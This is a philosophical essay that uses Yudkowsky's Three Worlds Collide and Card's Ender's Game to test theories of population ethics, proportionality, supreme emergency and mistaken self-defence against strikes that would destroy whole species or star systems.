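Giving later deaths slightly less weight barely changes the calculation for a strike, provided that ships are likely to fly. But if later deaths count for much less, the case for killing a billion people has to rest almost entirely on the first wave. A vaccine or a quarantine also has the most time to prevent the later deaths, so even someone who accepts the No-Difference View should hesitate to kill anyone now to avert them.

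## The Babyeaters: victims who exist only if the threat survives

The Climate War would change who is alive a century from now, but people would exist either way. Other threats create their own victims, so if the threat is destroyed, its future victims never exist and nobody exists in their place.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined such a threat in his novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). Ships in the story travel through starlines, wormholes that appear near stars. Opening a starline is expensive, but it then stays open, so a species can settle one star system after another. A human research ship follows a starline to a star that has just flared up and meets an alien ship that has also come to look at it. The aliens send over much of their library. The crew learns from it that the aliens eat their own children, and starts calling them Babyeaters.

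A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and about one grows up. The custom began when their ancestors took up farming and had more young than they could feed. Tribes punished any parent who was lenient with its own young. The Babyeaters' word for "good" means "to eat children". They now have the technology to have one child each, but they choose not to use it because they think killing children is the heart of morality.

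Yudkowsky makes clear that the children are conscious. "Babies" is a mistranslation, because they are closer to human preteens and have brains as large as an adult's. They talk, play and explore, run away when the adults come for them, and scream as they are swallowed. A child's brain is made of hard crystal that resists digestion, so it keeps working in the adult's stomach for about a month, probably in great pain. Every year the adults eat ten times as many children as there are adults.

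The ship's pilot wants to destroy the alien ship, raise an army and rescue the children. When a colleague asks what he will do when the children grow up and want to eat babies of their own, he suggests altering their genes so that each has a single child. The crew's psychologist thinks they would then loathe themselves, and that it would be kinder to kill them. Akon, the ship's commander, can think only of wiping out the species, imprisoning it forever or ignoring it, and he finds all three unacceptable.

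The biology is far-fetched. Yudkowsky admits in the comments under the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, that he needed baby-eating aliens and worked out their evolution afterwards. Another commenter argues that parents would more probably have evolved to feed their own young separately. But the proportion of young that die is not so strange. Knutsson (2019) points out in *The world destruction argument* that wild animals commonly have many offspring, most of which die young.

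### Why counting deaths no longer works

The reach test compares numbers of deaths. It never favours destroying a planet if the threat cannot leave, because the threat cannot kill more people than live there. The Babyeaters are an exception because they keep producing new victims. They are not much of a danger to anyone else, and the crew thinks they could not wipe out humanity even with a surprise attack. But in ten years they will eat a hundred children for every adult now alive, so if we count deaths, destroying them looks better than leaving them alone.

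But counting deaths would also favour destroying anyone, since everybody who is born dies and the surest way to prevent human deaths is to prevent human births. Counting deaths makes sense when the victims would otherwise have gone on living. The Babyeaters' future victims are contingent people, who would otherwise not have lived at all, so what matters is whether their lives are bad enough to be worth preventing.

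The children alive today, by contrast, exist whatever anybody decides, and an army that reached them in time could save them. Destroying the species would kill them, and with them every victim whom anyone could rescue. The only victims it would spare are future children, who would then never exist.

### What the next generation is worth

Suppose the adults eat 100 children for every 10 who grow up, a less grim ratio than in the story. If we measure the value of a life in good years, a child who grows up has a life worth 50. A child whom the adults eat has two good years, then a month of agony that cancels out 1, 5 or 10 good years, depending on how bad one thinks it is. That child's life is therefore worth +1, −3 or −8.

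There are four main ways to value these 110 lives:

- On the total view, we add up the value of every life, and a larger sum is better.
- On a simple person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Children who are never born are neither better nor worse off, so future children give us no reason to act either way.
- On the asymmetry, we have strong reason not to create lives that are not worth living and no comparable reason to create good ones. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines a life not worth living as one in which the evils outweigh the goods. On the strictest reading, good lives count for nothing.
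- On a purely suffering-focused view, only suffering counts, so the two good years do nothing to offset the agony.

The table gives the value of the next 110 children on each view. A negative number means there is a reason to prevent this generation.

| View | Agony cancels 1 good year | Agony cancels 5 good years | Agony cancels 10 good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +600 | +200 | −300 |
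| Simple person-affecting view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetry (strictest reading) | 0 | −300 | −800 |
| Only suffering counts | −100 | −500 | −1,000 |

On the total view, the answer changes when the agony cancels seven good years, because the eaten children's lives are then worth −500 together, which offsets the survivors' +500. If the adults eat 99 children for every survivor, as in the story, the answer changes at about two and a half years. On the asymmetry, it changes at two years, where an eaten child's life stops being worth living.

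Nobody has a good way to measure how good or bad a life is. Knutsson reports two experts' scores for the lives of American farm animals, from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, an agricultural economist gave 3 and an animal welfare expert gave −8. If they cannot agree on whether a chicken's life is worth living, a ship's crew can hardly be sure about the lives of crystalline aliens after reading about them for a day.

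The simple person-affecting view is hard to believe, because it implies that a couple who knew their child would feel nothing but agony would have no reason, for the child's sake, not to conceive it. People usually repair the view by saying that miserable children, once they exist, can complain about their lives, whereas happy children who never exist cannot complain about missing theirs, which gives the asymmetry. But this also excuses Clare, who could have had a longer-lived child by waiting two months, because the child she does have cannot complain either.

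Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a single explanation for both cases. Frick, who would rescue the trapped miner, compares creating people to making promises. You ought to keep any promise you make, so you have a reason not to make one you will break. But you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

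A further problem with the strictest reading of the asymmetry is that, if good lives count for nothing, there is a reason to prevent the next human generation too, since some people in every generation have lives that are not worth living. But *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* limits the claim to reasons that require us to act. Good lives might therefore justify accepting the risk of some bad ones, even though nobody is obliged to create good ones. Human parents could use this justification because their child will probably have a good life, but Babyeater parents could not if an eaten child's life is not worth living, because nearly all their children are eaten.

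The total view looks least plausible when the agony cancels five good years. The sum is then positive only because ten survivors are happy enough to outweigh a hundred children whose lives are bad overall, and those children get no benefit from the survivors' happiness.

The same reasoning applies to the infected planet if only its own people would ever settle the ten worlds and the organism would kill all their descendants at forty. Like Sarah's child, these descendants can only have a short life or none. Their lives are worth living, so on the asymmetry there is no reason to prevent them, and on the total view preventing them is a loss. A strike would then kill a billion people to save nobody. If the ten worlds are already inhabited, the total view instead makes the organism's attack on them even worse, because it also counts the good lives that the victims' descendants would have had.

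### Killing everyone to end suffering

If only suffering counts, there is a reason to prevent the next generation of Babyeaters however mild their suffering would be, and the same reason applies to the next generation of humans. Philosophers have used this since the 1950s as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should simply minimise suffering. The theory seems to imply that you should painlessly kill everyone if you could.

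Knutsson argues that this is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise the total. Traditional utilitarians would also have to kill everyone if the future were going to be bad on balance, or even in a good future if happier beings could replace everyone. Suppose the agony cancels only one good year, so that 110 Babyeater children are worth 600 in total. If the same worlds could support 20 human settlers with lives worth 50 each, the total would be 1,000, and the total view would favour killing the Babyeaters and settling their worlds.

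Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that the value of future lives cannot by itself justify killing the living. Utilitarians usually reply that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) instead bases negative utilitarianism on needs rather than suffering, so that it does not require us to end all sentient life.

### Destroying the Babyeaters or changing them

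A war to rescue the children would be easier to justify than the raid on Osirak, because the adults are already killing them. One of the crew insists that the Babyeaters are not evil. Even if that is true, it does not protect them on McMahan's account of liability, under which even a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable to be killed in defense of a victim. The narrow test of proportionality also allows a defender to kill several attackers to save one victim.

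Destroying the species is a different matter, because most of the people it would kill are children. If each adult eats ten children a year, and the children live for two years first, there are about twenty children alive for every adult. The children run from the adults because they want to live. A rescue would let them, while a quick death would at best spare them a worse one.

Someone who defends destruction therefore has to show all of the following:

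1. The lives of the eaten children are not worth living.
2. The survivors' good lives do not make up for them.
3. Preventing such lives can justify killing people who are alive now and not liable.
4. Nothing milder would work.

Forcing the Babyeaters to change requires much less justification than destroying them. The survivors would still be born, so we don't have to decide whether their good lives outweigh the bad lives of the children who are eaten. We also don't have to show that an eaten child's life is worse than nothing, only that the child would be better off growing up.

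The crew eventually finds a better plan than Akon's three options. A third, far more advanced species, the Superhappies, has arrived, and its biotechnology might be able to alter the children's minds so that they do not grow up wanting to eat babies. The humans would sterilise the adults and imprison those who resist. If that cost too much, they would kill most of the adults but keep enough in prison to preserve their culture for the children.

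The Superhappies would instead change the life cycle so that children become conscious only after the age at which the adults eat them. The young would still flee and scream, but they would not suffer. This also avoids the psychologist's worry, because the adults could go on eating babies. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse and intend to impose the change by force.

Some of the story's readers thought this would be genocide, because a people that loses its deepest values is no longer the same people. Others replied that one could keep the adults apart and alter only children who are not yet conscious, so nobody would stop being who they already were. The second group seems right that altering these children is not killing. But locking up or sterilising every adult would still gravely wrong anyone who was not liable to it.

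The closest real argument is in McMahan (2010). *The Meat Eaters* asks whether we should let carnivorous species such as lions die out, or turn them into plant-eaters, if we could do so without ecological disaster. McMahan admits that a radical genetic change might amount to extinction, but argues that the extinction of a species need not harm its members. He imagines a chemical in their food that makes them sterile and also lengthens their lives. The only loss would then be the value of the species itself, which he doubts is great because species shade into one another and biologists have no agreed way to divide them.

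McMahan concludes that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct. *Nature without suffering* (2024) argues that turning predators into plant-eaters would be better, because it is more likely to preserve biodiversity and win democratic support.

The Babyeaters have more to lose than lions do. They have literature, science and settled views about eating their children, and they would fight a forced change. The result might be a long war across all their worlds, but it would still kill fewer people than destroying the Babyeaters, and it would leave some of the children alive.

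### What expansion adds

The number of future victims depends on how far the Babyeaters spread. Suppose the adults on each world eat 100 million children per generation. If they stay on ten worlds, they will eat 10 billion children in ten generations. If the number of worlds instead doubles every generation, they will eat about a trillion.

A strike today would kill the same number of people with or without expansion, so expansion makes the argument for it about a hundred times stronger, provided that preventing bad lives can justify killing at all. Expansion doesn't support that claim. It multiplies the value of the Babyeaters' future without changing whether that value is positive or negative. If the agony cancels out only five good years, then on the total view every new world makes things better, and we should help the Babyeaters build ships.

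Expansion also strengthens the case for a milder policy. In this example, confining the Babyeaters to ten worlds would prevent the births of ninety-nine per cent of the children who would be eaten, while killing at most the crews who tried to break out. Destruction would then have to be justified by the remaining one per cent. Confinement would be hard in the story, where nobody can hide a starline or close it by ordinary means. It would also do nothing for the children on the ten worlds, including those alive now, who have the strongest claim to help.

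### Whether outsiders may interfere

One might object that none of this is our business. In the discussion below *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a blog post recommending the story, the novelist Peter Watts argued that suffering depends on what people are used to. Two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving person but make Bill Gates miserable. Watts thought it dangerous to treat one's own culture's standards as universal, and added that when groups have done so, "it has rarely ended well".

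A reader replied that everyone had been discussing the morality of the one per cent who survive, and that the ninety-nine per cent who die slowly have a perspective too. This is a good answer because the children do not share the custom that kills them, so respecting "the Babyeaters' values" means respecting the adults' values.

McMahan answers a similar objection about predators. He grants that our reason to prevent harm we aren't responsible for is weaker than our reason not to cause harm. But he thinks suffering harms an animal no matter who inflicts it. So the objection may reduce how much outsiders must sacrifice to help the children, but it doesn't show that they should do nothing.

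Another of Watts's readers doubted that the crew could know what the children feel, since for all the humans know, the Babyeaters believe that anyone they eat goes straight to heaven. Yudkowsky's descriptions rule out most doubts of this kind, but a real crew would have only a machine translation, and mistakes would matter far more if it planned to destroy a species than if it planned a rescue.

Akon has a separate reason for not attacking the alien ship. Its crew saw the humans first and did not fire, even after they could have worked out that humans do not eat their children. Akon refuses to be the one to bring back war after centuries of peace. The crew's trust is a reason not to betray them, but it does not show that the Babyeaters are entitled to go on eating children.

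The objection is harder to dismiss when humans are the ones being judged by outsiders. The Superhappies have abolished their own pain, and they regard human pain much as humans regard baby-eating. They point out that human children do not share the adults' philosophical reasons for keeping pain and want it to stop. If humans may override the Babyeaters for the sake of Babyeater children, the Superhappies can claim the same right over humans.

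Most human children grow up and can decide for themselves whether their pain was worth it, while the children the Babyeaters eat never get the chance. A rule that lets outsiders use force to save children from death, but not from every broken finger, would permit force against the Babyeaters but not against humanity. The Superhappies do not accept such a rule, and they are much too strong for the humans to fight.

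## Huygens: destroying an inhabited system to cut the only route

The Superhappies planned to change humanity as well as the Babyeaters. Humans would have to give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles and, as a concession to Babyeater values, have extra infants and eat most of them shortly before the infants became conscious. In exchange, the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans enjoy. The crew estimated that the Superhappies were two hundred years ahead and thought at least fifteen times as fast, so nobody believed that humanity could refuse.

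Then the ship's engineer noticed that one physical constant was ten billion times larger in the Babyeaters' data than in human textbooks. He tested it with the ship's drive and found that the Babyeaters were right. Human physicists had falsified the figure to hide that an ordinary starship can make a star explode. An exploding star loses its starlines, so a ship could cut humanity off from the Superhappies by destroying a star on the route between them.

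Akon accepted the terms anyway. Yudkowsky wrote two endings from this point. In the one he calls true, the ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, knocks Akon out because Akon would have kept his word. The Confessor then orders the ship back to Huygens, the colony system it had come from. Fifteen billion people live there, and the only route from the star where the three species met to the rest of human space passes through it.

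On arrival the crew announces that the starline from Huygens to Earth will close in three hours and forty-one minutes, and that everyone left in the system will die within half an hour of that. They tell anyone with a ship to fill it with children and go. The president of the Huygens clearing house answers that this is too little time to get even a tenth of the planet's children out. In eight hours, she says, ships from Earth could take everyone. She adds that nobody has tested the method, which might burn the planet and leave the star intact. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the crew's ship, but her Confessor stuns her. The star's explosion kills the crew and the children on ships still waiting at the transit point, seconds too late to leave.

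### A bridge with people on it

Israel's bombing of Osirak destroyed the thing Israel feared, but destroying Huygens does not harm the Superhappies. It is more like blowing up a bridge crowded with refugees to stop an invading army. None of the fifteen billion inhabitants is liable, and unlike the people on the infected planet, none of them could carry the threat anywhere. The crew gains nothing from their deaths and would have been glad to find the system empty, so the inhabitants are like the workman on the side track in the trolley problem.

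The people of Huygens were also not about to die. They would have lived on in an altered form if the crew had done nothing, whereas Geary could say that Surocco's store was going to burn within minutes. Under the reach test, the crew can therefore subtract much less from the harm of the strike.

The crew first considered blowing up the star where the three species had met, which would have protected humanity just as well and killed only the crew. But the Superhappies also needed that star to reach the Babyeaters, so the adults would have gone on eating their children indefinitely. Destroying Huygens instead left the Superhappies free to intervene.

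This is a serious problem for the claim that the strike was necessary. Either explosion would have saved the rest of humanity, so saving humanity cannot be the reason for choosing the one that killed fifteen billion more people. The extra deaths helped only the Babyeater children. There were a great many of them: each adult eats about ten children a year, so 1.5 billion adults would eat as many children in one year as there were people in Huygens. But to help them the crew had to kill the people of Huygens, whereas destroying the other star would have meant stopping someone else from rescuing the children. Most people who think killing is worse than failing to save would see a difference there, though perhaps a small one, since stopping a rescue is close to killing, as when a man cuts a lifeguard's rope.

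Readers of the story suggested plans that would have spared Huygens without abandoning the children. The ship could have waited at the meeting place until the Superhappy fleet had gone through to the Babyeaters, then blown up the star there. Or the crew could have threatened to blow up the star unless the Superhappies left humanity alone. The crew never discusses either plan, and either might have failed, since the Superhappies had already destroyed the Babyeater ship after learning that it was not Akon's ally.

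### Whether the Superhappies would find another way

Even if Huygens were the only star worth considering, the strike would achieve nothing lasting if the Superhappies found another route, and several readers thought they soon would. The Superhappy ship was growing at two per cent an hour on the debris around the meeting star, fast enough to split in two every thirty-five hours. A species whose ships multiply that fast could explore very quickly.

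Yudkowsky replied in the comments that starlines have nothing to do with ordinary distance. More than a billion of them lead away from the Sun, and none of the stars humans have reached is close enough to see from Earth or any colony. With Huygens gone, he thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that humans would ever find either species again. He added that the Superhappies could expand very fast, but it was not clear that they were doing so.

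One reader answered that exponential growth soon overcomes a small probability, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose only one starline in 10²⁰ leads the Superhappies to a human world. If they explore one new starline in the first year and double the number every year, they will have explored 10²⁰ of them in about 67 years. If the odds are one in 10⁴⁰, it takes about 133 years. Making the network 10²⁰ times larger therefore delays them by only about 66 years, and Yudkowsky's reply works only if the Superhappies expand slowly or stop. He had already thought of a similar problem, and suggested that advanced species might leave the starline network.

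If the strike delays the threat by only a century or so, it is worth much less, especially since the story's humans live for centuries. The reasoning is also hard to limit to Huygens. Most colonies are one jump from Earth, and one reader argued that if it was right to destroy Huygens, it was plausibly right to destroy Earth too. That would break humanity into fragments, and no single alien species would be likely to find them all. Another reader pointed out that each fragment would in turn meet aliens and have to keep splitting.

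### How bad the alteration has to be

The Superhappies alter people without killing them, so counting deaths is not enough. Let w be the harm of forcibly altering one person, as a fraction of the harm of death. Assume that a trillion people live beyond Huygens and that the Superhappies are certain to alter all of them.

If nobody strikes, the Superhappies alter 1,015 billion people, including the population of Huygens. If altering one person is w times as bad as one death, that is as bad as w × 1,015 billion deaths. If the crew strikes and the route stays cut, 15 billion people die. On a simple count, the strike is therefore better if w is more than 15/1,015, or about 1.5 per cent.

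That threshold is low. For someone with forty years left to live, 1.5 per cent of a death is about seven months, and many people would give up seven months of life to remain as they are. But w is an average, and some people would gain from the change. Suppose that one person in ten finds alteration as bad as death, while each of the other nine gains a tenth as much as they would lose by dying. The average w is then 0.1 − 0.09, or 1 per cent, which is too low to justify the strike.

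The value of w also depends on when we ask people. Most are terrified beforehand but would be glad afterwards. If we went by their later view, w would be negative, and the strike would kill fifteen billion people to prevent a benefit. But later contentment cannot settle the matter, because any procedure that made its victims pleased with the result would pass that test, whatever else it did to them. Earlier fear is not very reliable either, since people often dread changes that they then get used to.

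Counting future generations does not easily lower the bar for a strike either. People born after the alteration would have lost nothing, and most of them would never have existed without it, like the people in the climate-change example. They strengthen the case for a strike only if the disappearance of ordinary human life is bad in itself, apart from any harm to particular people.

The strike is harder to justify if it may fail. Let s be the chance that the star explodes as planned and the Superhappies never find another route. The strike is better if w exceeds 15/(15 + 1,000s). This threshold is 2.9 per cent when s is 0.5, 13 per cent when s is 0.1, and 60 per cent when s is 0.01. If the readers were right about other routes, alteration would have to be more than half as bad as death for the strike to be better.

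### Four hours and nineteen minutes

Yudkowsky explained that blowing up a star of that size takes three hours and forty-one minutes. The crew therefore began at once. Starting four hours and nineteen minutes later would have given Huygens eight hours, and each minute of that delay would have saved about 58 million people on average.

The danger was that the Superhappies might arrive while the crew waited. If waiting raises the chance of this by q, it saves 15 billion lives but adds an expected loss of q × w × 1,015 billion. The crew should therefore wait if q is less than about 1.5 per cent divided by w.

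| How bad alteration is compared with death (w) | Waiting is better if it adds less than this to the risk (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 30% |

The Superhappies had told Akon that they would deal with the Babyeaters first, which would take several weeks. If they were equally likely to arrive at any hour in the next three weeks, then q, the chance added by the delay, was about 0.9 per cent, and the crew should have waited even if alteration was as bad as death. But the Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, so four hours is several days to them, and in the other ending their ambassadors arrive close behind the ship. Yudkowsky later wrote that in the true ending they had no forces near enough to secure Huygens in time. The crew could not have known how near the Superhappies were, and nobody answered when the president asked whether they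 knew that the aliens were following so closely.

Her Confessor argued that any increase in the risk was too much with the whole species at stake. That would be true only if the loss were infinite, or so large that no number of lives in Huygens could outweigh it. If alteration is a tenth as bad as death, which is still like losing four years out of forty, haste was justified only if delay added at least fifteen percentage points to the risk. The untested method was a further reason to wait. With an even chance that the cut would work and w at 10 per cent, the crew could have accepted an added risk of up to 28 per cent, because if they had waited, a botched explosion would have burned an empty planet. The crew probably should have waited.

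### Lesser evils and thresholds

Most moral theories reject the simple count's assumption that a killing is no worse than any other death. With the earlier illustrative margin of ten lives saved for each extra life lost, w must exceed about 13 per cent, or five years out of forty. Anyone who defends the strike as a lesser evil must also say whether a trillion moderate harms can add up to something vastly worse than billions of deaths.

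Threshold deontology is a more general view of the same kind. It holds that some acts, such as killing innocent people, are forbidden even when they would do more good than harm, unless the consequences of holding back are terrible enough. Its main difficulty is that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. If the threshold is a million deaths, we must let 999,999 people die but may kill to save a million. A blurred threshold avoids the sudden jump, but its defenders still have to explain why it lies around a million rather than a thousand.

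For Huygens, the kind of threshold matters even more than its size. If the threshold is a fixed total of a million deaths, alteration passes it, since at a w of 1.5 per cent alteration is as bad as 15 billion deaths. If the threshold is a thousand people saved for each person killed, the crew could not meet it, because only about 67 people live beyond Huygens for each person in it. And if only consequences matter once the threshold is passed, the crew still had to choose the least harmful way of acting, which probably meant waiting.

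### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's version of this idea is the best known. Primoratz (2011) explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that, for Walzer, a community faces a supreme emergency when a threat is imminent and its consequences would be morally unthinkable. Walzer's example is Britain early in the Second World War, when it seemed to be the last obstacle to Nazi rule over most of Europe. He thinks the first stage of the bombing of German cities was both justified and a crime, so the leaders who ordered it did right and were still guilty. He would extend this justification, with some hesitation, to a single nation facing extermination or enslavement.

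Walzer worries most about the loss of a community's "ongoingness" and the disappearance of "people like us", which is very close to what the Superhappies intend. Primoratz would allow the exception only to prevent the extermination of a people or its ethnic cleansing from its land. He leaves out enslavement because people would still prefer it to extermination and can hope to be free one day. Forced alteration falls between enslavement and extermination. Its victims survive, but it is as final as extermination because nobody who had been through it would want to go back. Primoratz includes ethnic cleansing because uprooting a people ends its way of life almost as effectively as killing it, and on that reasoning alteration might qualify too.

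But others can claim the same permission. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether our enemies could use the idea too, and the Babyeaters in Yudkowsky's story are an awkward example, because they are about to lose by force the thing they value most. If humans may kill fifteen billion innocent people to stay human, it is hard to see why the Babyeaters may not kill innocent people to go on eating their children. The president of Huygens could also have claimed a supreme emergency when she threatened to destroy the ship, since her community faced extermination within hours.

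Walzer could answer that humanity is the larger community, and that eating children is not worth protecting. But these replies depend on the size and value of what is at stake, as any lesser-evil argument does, so the idea of a supreme emergency adds little. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues similarly that such emergencies need no new rules because they are one important example of justified violations of rights. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's exception as narrow and consistent with his belief in several kinds of moral value.

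According to Primoratz, Stephen Nathanson fears that people will see a supreme emergency in any frightening situation, as many Americans might have done after 11 September 2001, and concludes that civilian immunity should be absolute. Brian Orend thinks that every option is wrong in a true emergency. He says leaders will then fight for survival like frightened animals, which may excuse their actions but does not justify them. Primoratz objects that governments make such decisions in committees, after weighing the alternatives. Orend's excuse fits the crew even less well, since their strike killed them too.

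### Emergencies without an enemy

Walzer's emergencies come from enemies who mean harm, whereas the Superhappies love humanity and think they are helping it. The philosopher Per Sandin examines threats without malice in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*. In his example, a lethal new flu virus is emerging among poor farmers because they live so close to their pigs and ducks. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. The only way to prevent a pandemic is to isolate them or force them to take drugs that sometimes kill.

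Sandin thinks Walzer's argument can be extended to such a case, because a plague can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. But he doubts the argument is sound, because communities come and go without morality ending. The argument might also let a small community save itself by killing far more people than it contains, provided the deaths were scattered so that no other community died out. The crew at Huygens did the reverse, wiping out one whole community to spare far more people a harm other than death.

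Orend offers rules for acting in an emergency, including announcing your plans and asking other countries for help. Sandin replies that an announcement may backfire, since the farmers might flee and spread the virus. The crew's broadcast nearly did backfire by bringing them the president's threat. Sandin also doubts that people in a crisis can tell whether their remedy will cause something worse. Before the first atomic test, scientists had to calculate whether the bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. They ruled it out, but Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong. The crew took a similar risk with its untested explosion.

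The main limitation of Sandin's paper is that it mostly gives reasons to be wary of emergency arguments, which does not tell the crew whether to act. His farmers are also the source of the virus, so a doctor who isolates them is at least acting on the people who spread the danger, whereas the people of Huygens only live along its route.

### Adding up a trillion claims

All these views allow many people's losses to together outweigh a death. Contractualists reject this and compare complaints one by one. Each person in Huygens would lose their life, while each person beyond it would lose only a fraction w of a life. If w is less than 1, every victim of the strike has a stronger complaint than anyone it protects, so the crew may not strike, even if w is 0.9 and a trillion trillion people live beyond Huygens.

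Some people would rather die than be altered, and their complaint against the Superhappies may be as strong as the one the people of Huygens have against the crew. But they could still choose to die, while the people of Huygens had no choice.

Refusing to add up different people's losses is hard to accept, because it seems to forbid letting one person die to save a billion others from paralysis. But if we add up every loss, enough headaches would outweigh a death. A compromise is to add up only losses that are each serious enough to be weighed against the loss on the other side. Paralysis could then count against a death, but no number of headaches could.

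On this compromise, the figure of 1.5 per cent does little to support the strike. Seven months out of forty years is probably too small a loss to compete with being killed, so a trillion such losses would not justify killing. The crew needs to show that alteration is a grave loss for each person. It is again hard to know where to draw the line, because losing a leg might compete with death, losing a foot with losing a leg, and losing a toe with losing a foot. Enough of these steps lead to losses that the compromise was meant to exclude.

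### The ending in which humanity accepts

Yudkowsky stopped the story as the Confessor drew his stun gun, and said his second ending would count as the true one only if a reader thought of it before he posted the first. Readers proposed destroying Huygens.

The first ending appeared on 4 February 2009, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*. In it the Confessor stuns the ship's pilot, who has lunged forward in a rage, and the bargain stands. Some weeks later, crowds on Earth watch the Superhappy ships arrive. A quarter of the crew have killed themselves, and Akon thinks the proportion is probably higher on Earth. Many parents have also killed their children. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain once more and weeps, and the story ends with him living happily ever after.

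Many readers preferred this to the destruction of Huygens. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* calls it one of the most common reactions to the story. It explains that the usual objection to a painless life is really to wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres at the expense of everything else, whereas the Superhappies have friends, make discoveries, and came to look at the exploding star out of curiosity. Other readers saw little harm in eating infants who had never been conscious, or thought humanity would be wise to join a powerful friend before it met a worse species. Akon had different reasons. Blowing up the meeting star would have abandoned the Babyeater children, and he thought that because the Superhappies had cooperated as fairly as they could, humanity should do the same.

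The best objection to the compromise is that repeating it with each new species would gradually dilute everyone's values until nothing was left. A reader in the discussion on *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* instead blamed the lack of choice, arguing that people with no acceptable options do desperate things. Another reader had suggested that the Superhappies could switch pain off by default and let adults switch it back on. That would protect children, who never agreed to suffer, and let adults who valued the capacity for pain have it.

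The suicides are the weak point in the argument for accepting. If only 1.5 per cent of the trillion people killed themselves, about as many would die as at Huygens. If a quarter did, as on the ship, about 250 billion would die, roughly seventeen times as many. Readers who preferred this ending because it spared fifteen billion lives must expect very few suicides, or think that a death someone chooses counts for much less than a killing. The second view is reasonable for the adults, but it doesn't cover the children whose parents killed them. The government kept all of this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it.

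## The Formics and Lusitania: a mistaken strike and the option of quarantine

The crew at Huygens knew what the Superhappies wanted because the Superhappies had told them, but in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), humanity wipes out a species it has never managed to talk to. The Formics, insect-like aliens whom the humans call buggers, have invaded twice, and Earth has barely survived. Its commanders train gifted children to fight them. The best of these, Ender Wiggin, thinks he is playing a simulation when he sacrifices his whole fleet to fire a new weapon at the Formic home world. The ships are real, and the weapon destroys the planet. All the Formic queens are on it, and the other Formics cannot live without a queen, so the whole species dies.

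Years later Ender finds one surviving queen, dormant in a cocoon, who can speak into his mind. She tells him that the Formics had taken humans for animals because they could not imagine thinking creatures without a shared mind, and that they stopped coming when they understood their mistake. SuperSummary's study guide to the sequel *Xenocide* calls the earlier violence a tragic misunderstanding. By the queen's account, no third invasion was coming, but she is the only witness. In a later book Ender learns that the queens had abandoned their forward positions and gathered at home before they could have known about the weapon. That fits her account, but it would also fit an enemy regrouping for another attack.

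### How the fear formed

SparkNotes quotes a conversation in which Ender asks Colonel Graff, who runs his training, why there is a war. Graff says that when strangers have no way of explaining themselves, you can't rule out that they mean to kill you. Ender asks what would happen if they left the Formics alone. Graff answers that the Formics came to humanity first, and could have left it alone a hundred years earlier if they had wanted to. Ender starts to suggest that they may not have known humans were intelligent.

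Ender's guess is right, and Graff's evidence does not count against it, because either a hostile species or an ignorant one would have launched the First Invasion. Once they had fought humans and had a chance to learn, a hostile species would probably come back, while one that had learned better would stay away. By the time of this conversation, the Formics had stayed away for decades.

The longer a hostile species would need to build and send another fleet, the less that silence should have reassured anyone. Suppose the commanders began 90 per cent sure that the Formics meant to return. If a hostile species had an even chance of staying quiet for that long, the silence should have lowered their confidence to about 82 per cent. If it had only a one in ten chance, their confidence should have fallen to about 47 per cent. But nobody on Earth knew enough about the Formics to choose between these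 figures, and even the lower one left a terrifying risk of extinction.

It was therefore reasonable to fear a third invasion, but less so to treat destroying the home world as the only protection against one. The human fleets had set out decades before Ender was born, and Earth could talk to them instantly by ansible, so the commanders had a long time to reconsider. They used that time to study how the Formics fought. They could have kept the new weapon to defend Earth, or aimed it at the Formic warships and spared the planet. Neither plan was safe, since Earth had nearly lost twice and its ships at the home world were badly outnumbered. But the officers were about to destroy an entire species, so they needed better evidence than Israel needed to bomb a reactor.

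### Justified or only excused

Lawyers distinguish between justification and excuse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, someone who claims a justification maintains that the act was right, while someone who claims an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies personal responsibility, as an insane killer might.

It is hard to say whether a strike based on a reasonable mistake is justified or only excused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a homeowner who has heard that a murderer is on the loose. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask for a telephone, and she takes aim at him. Her evidence supports shooting, but he has done nothing to lose his rights. On one view, justification depends on the facts, so shooting him would be wrong and she could at most be excused. Some philosophers add that the twin may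 kill her to save himself, because she is responsible for the threat even though she is not to blame for it.

*The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* defends the opposite view, that a person has the right to respond to what reasonably appears to be an attack. It argues that treating the mistake as a mere excuse leads to odd results when somebody defends a third party. A case discussed in *Self-Defense and Culpability* also supports this view. Someone shoots an attacker whose revolver is only partly loaded, and the chamber about to fire turns out to have been empty. It seems strange to approve of the shooting and then condemn it on learning this.

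Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, explains why these cases differ. In one example, a man follows a woman down an alley at night and rushes at her, meaning only to scare her, and she tases him. In another, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a certain man is an assassin. When he comes up to shake her hand, she tases him. Both women are mistaken despite having good evidence, but most people think only the second man has been wronged.

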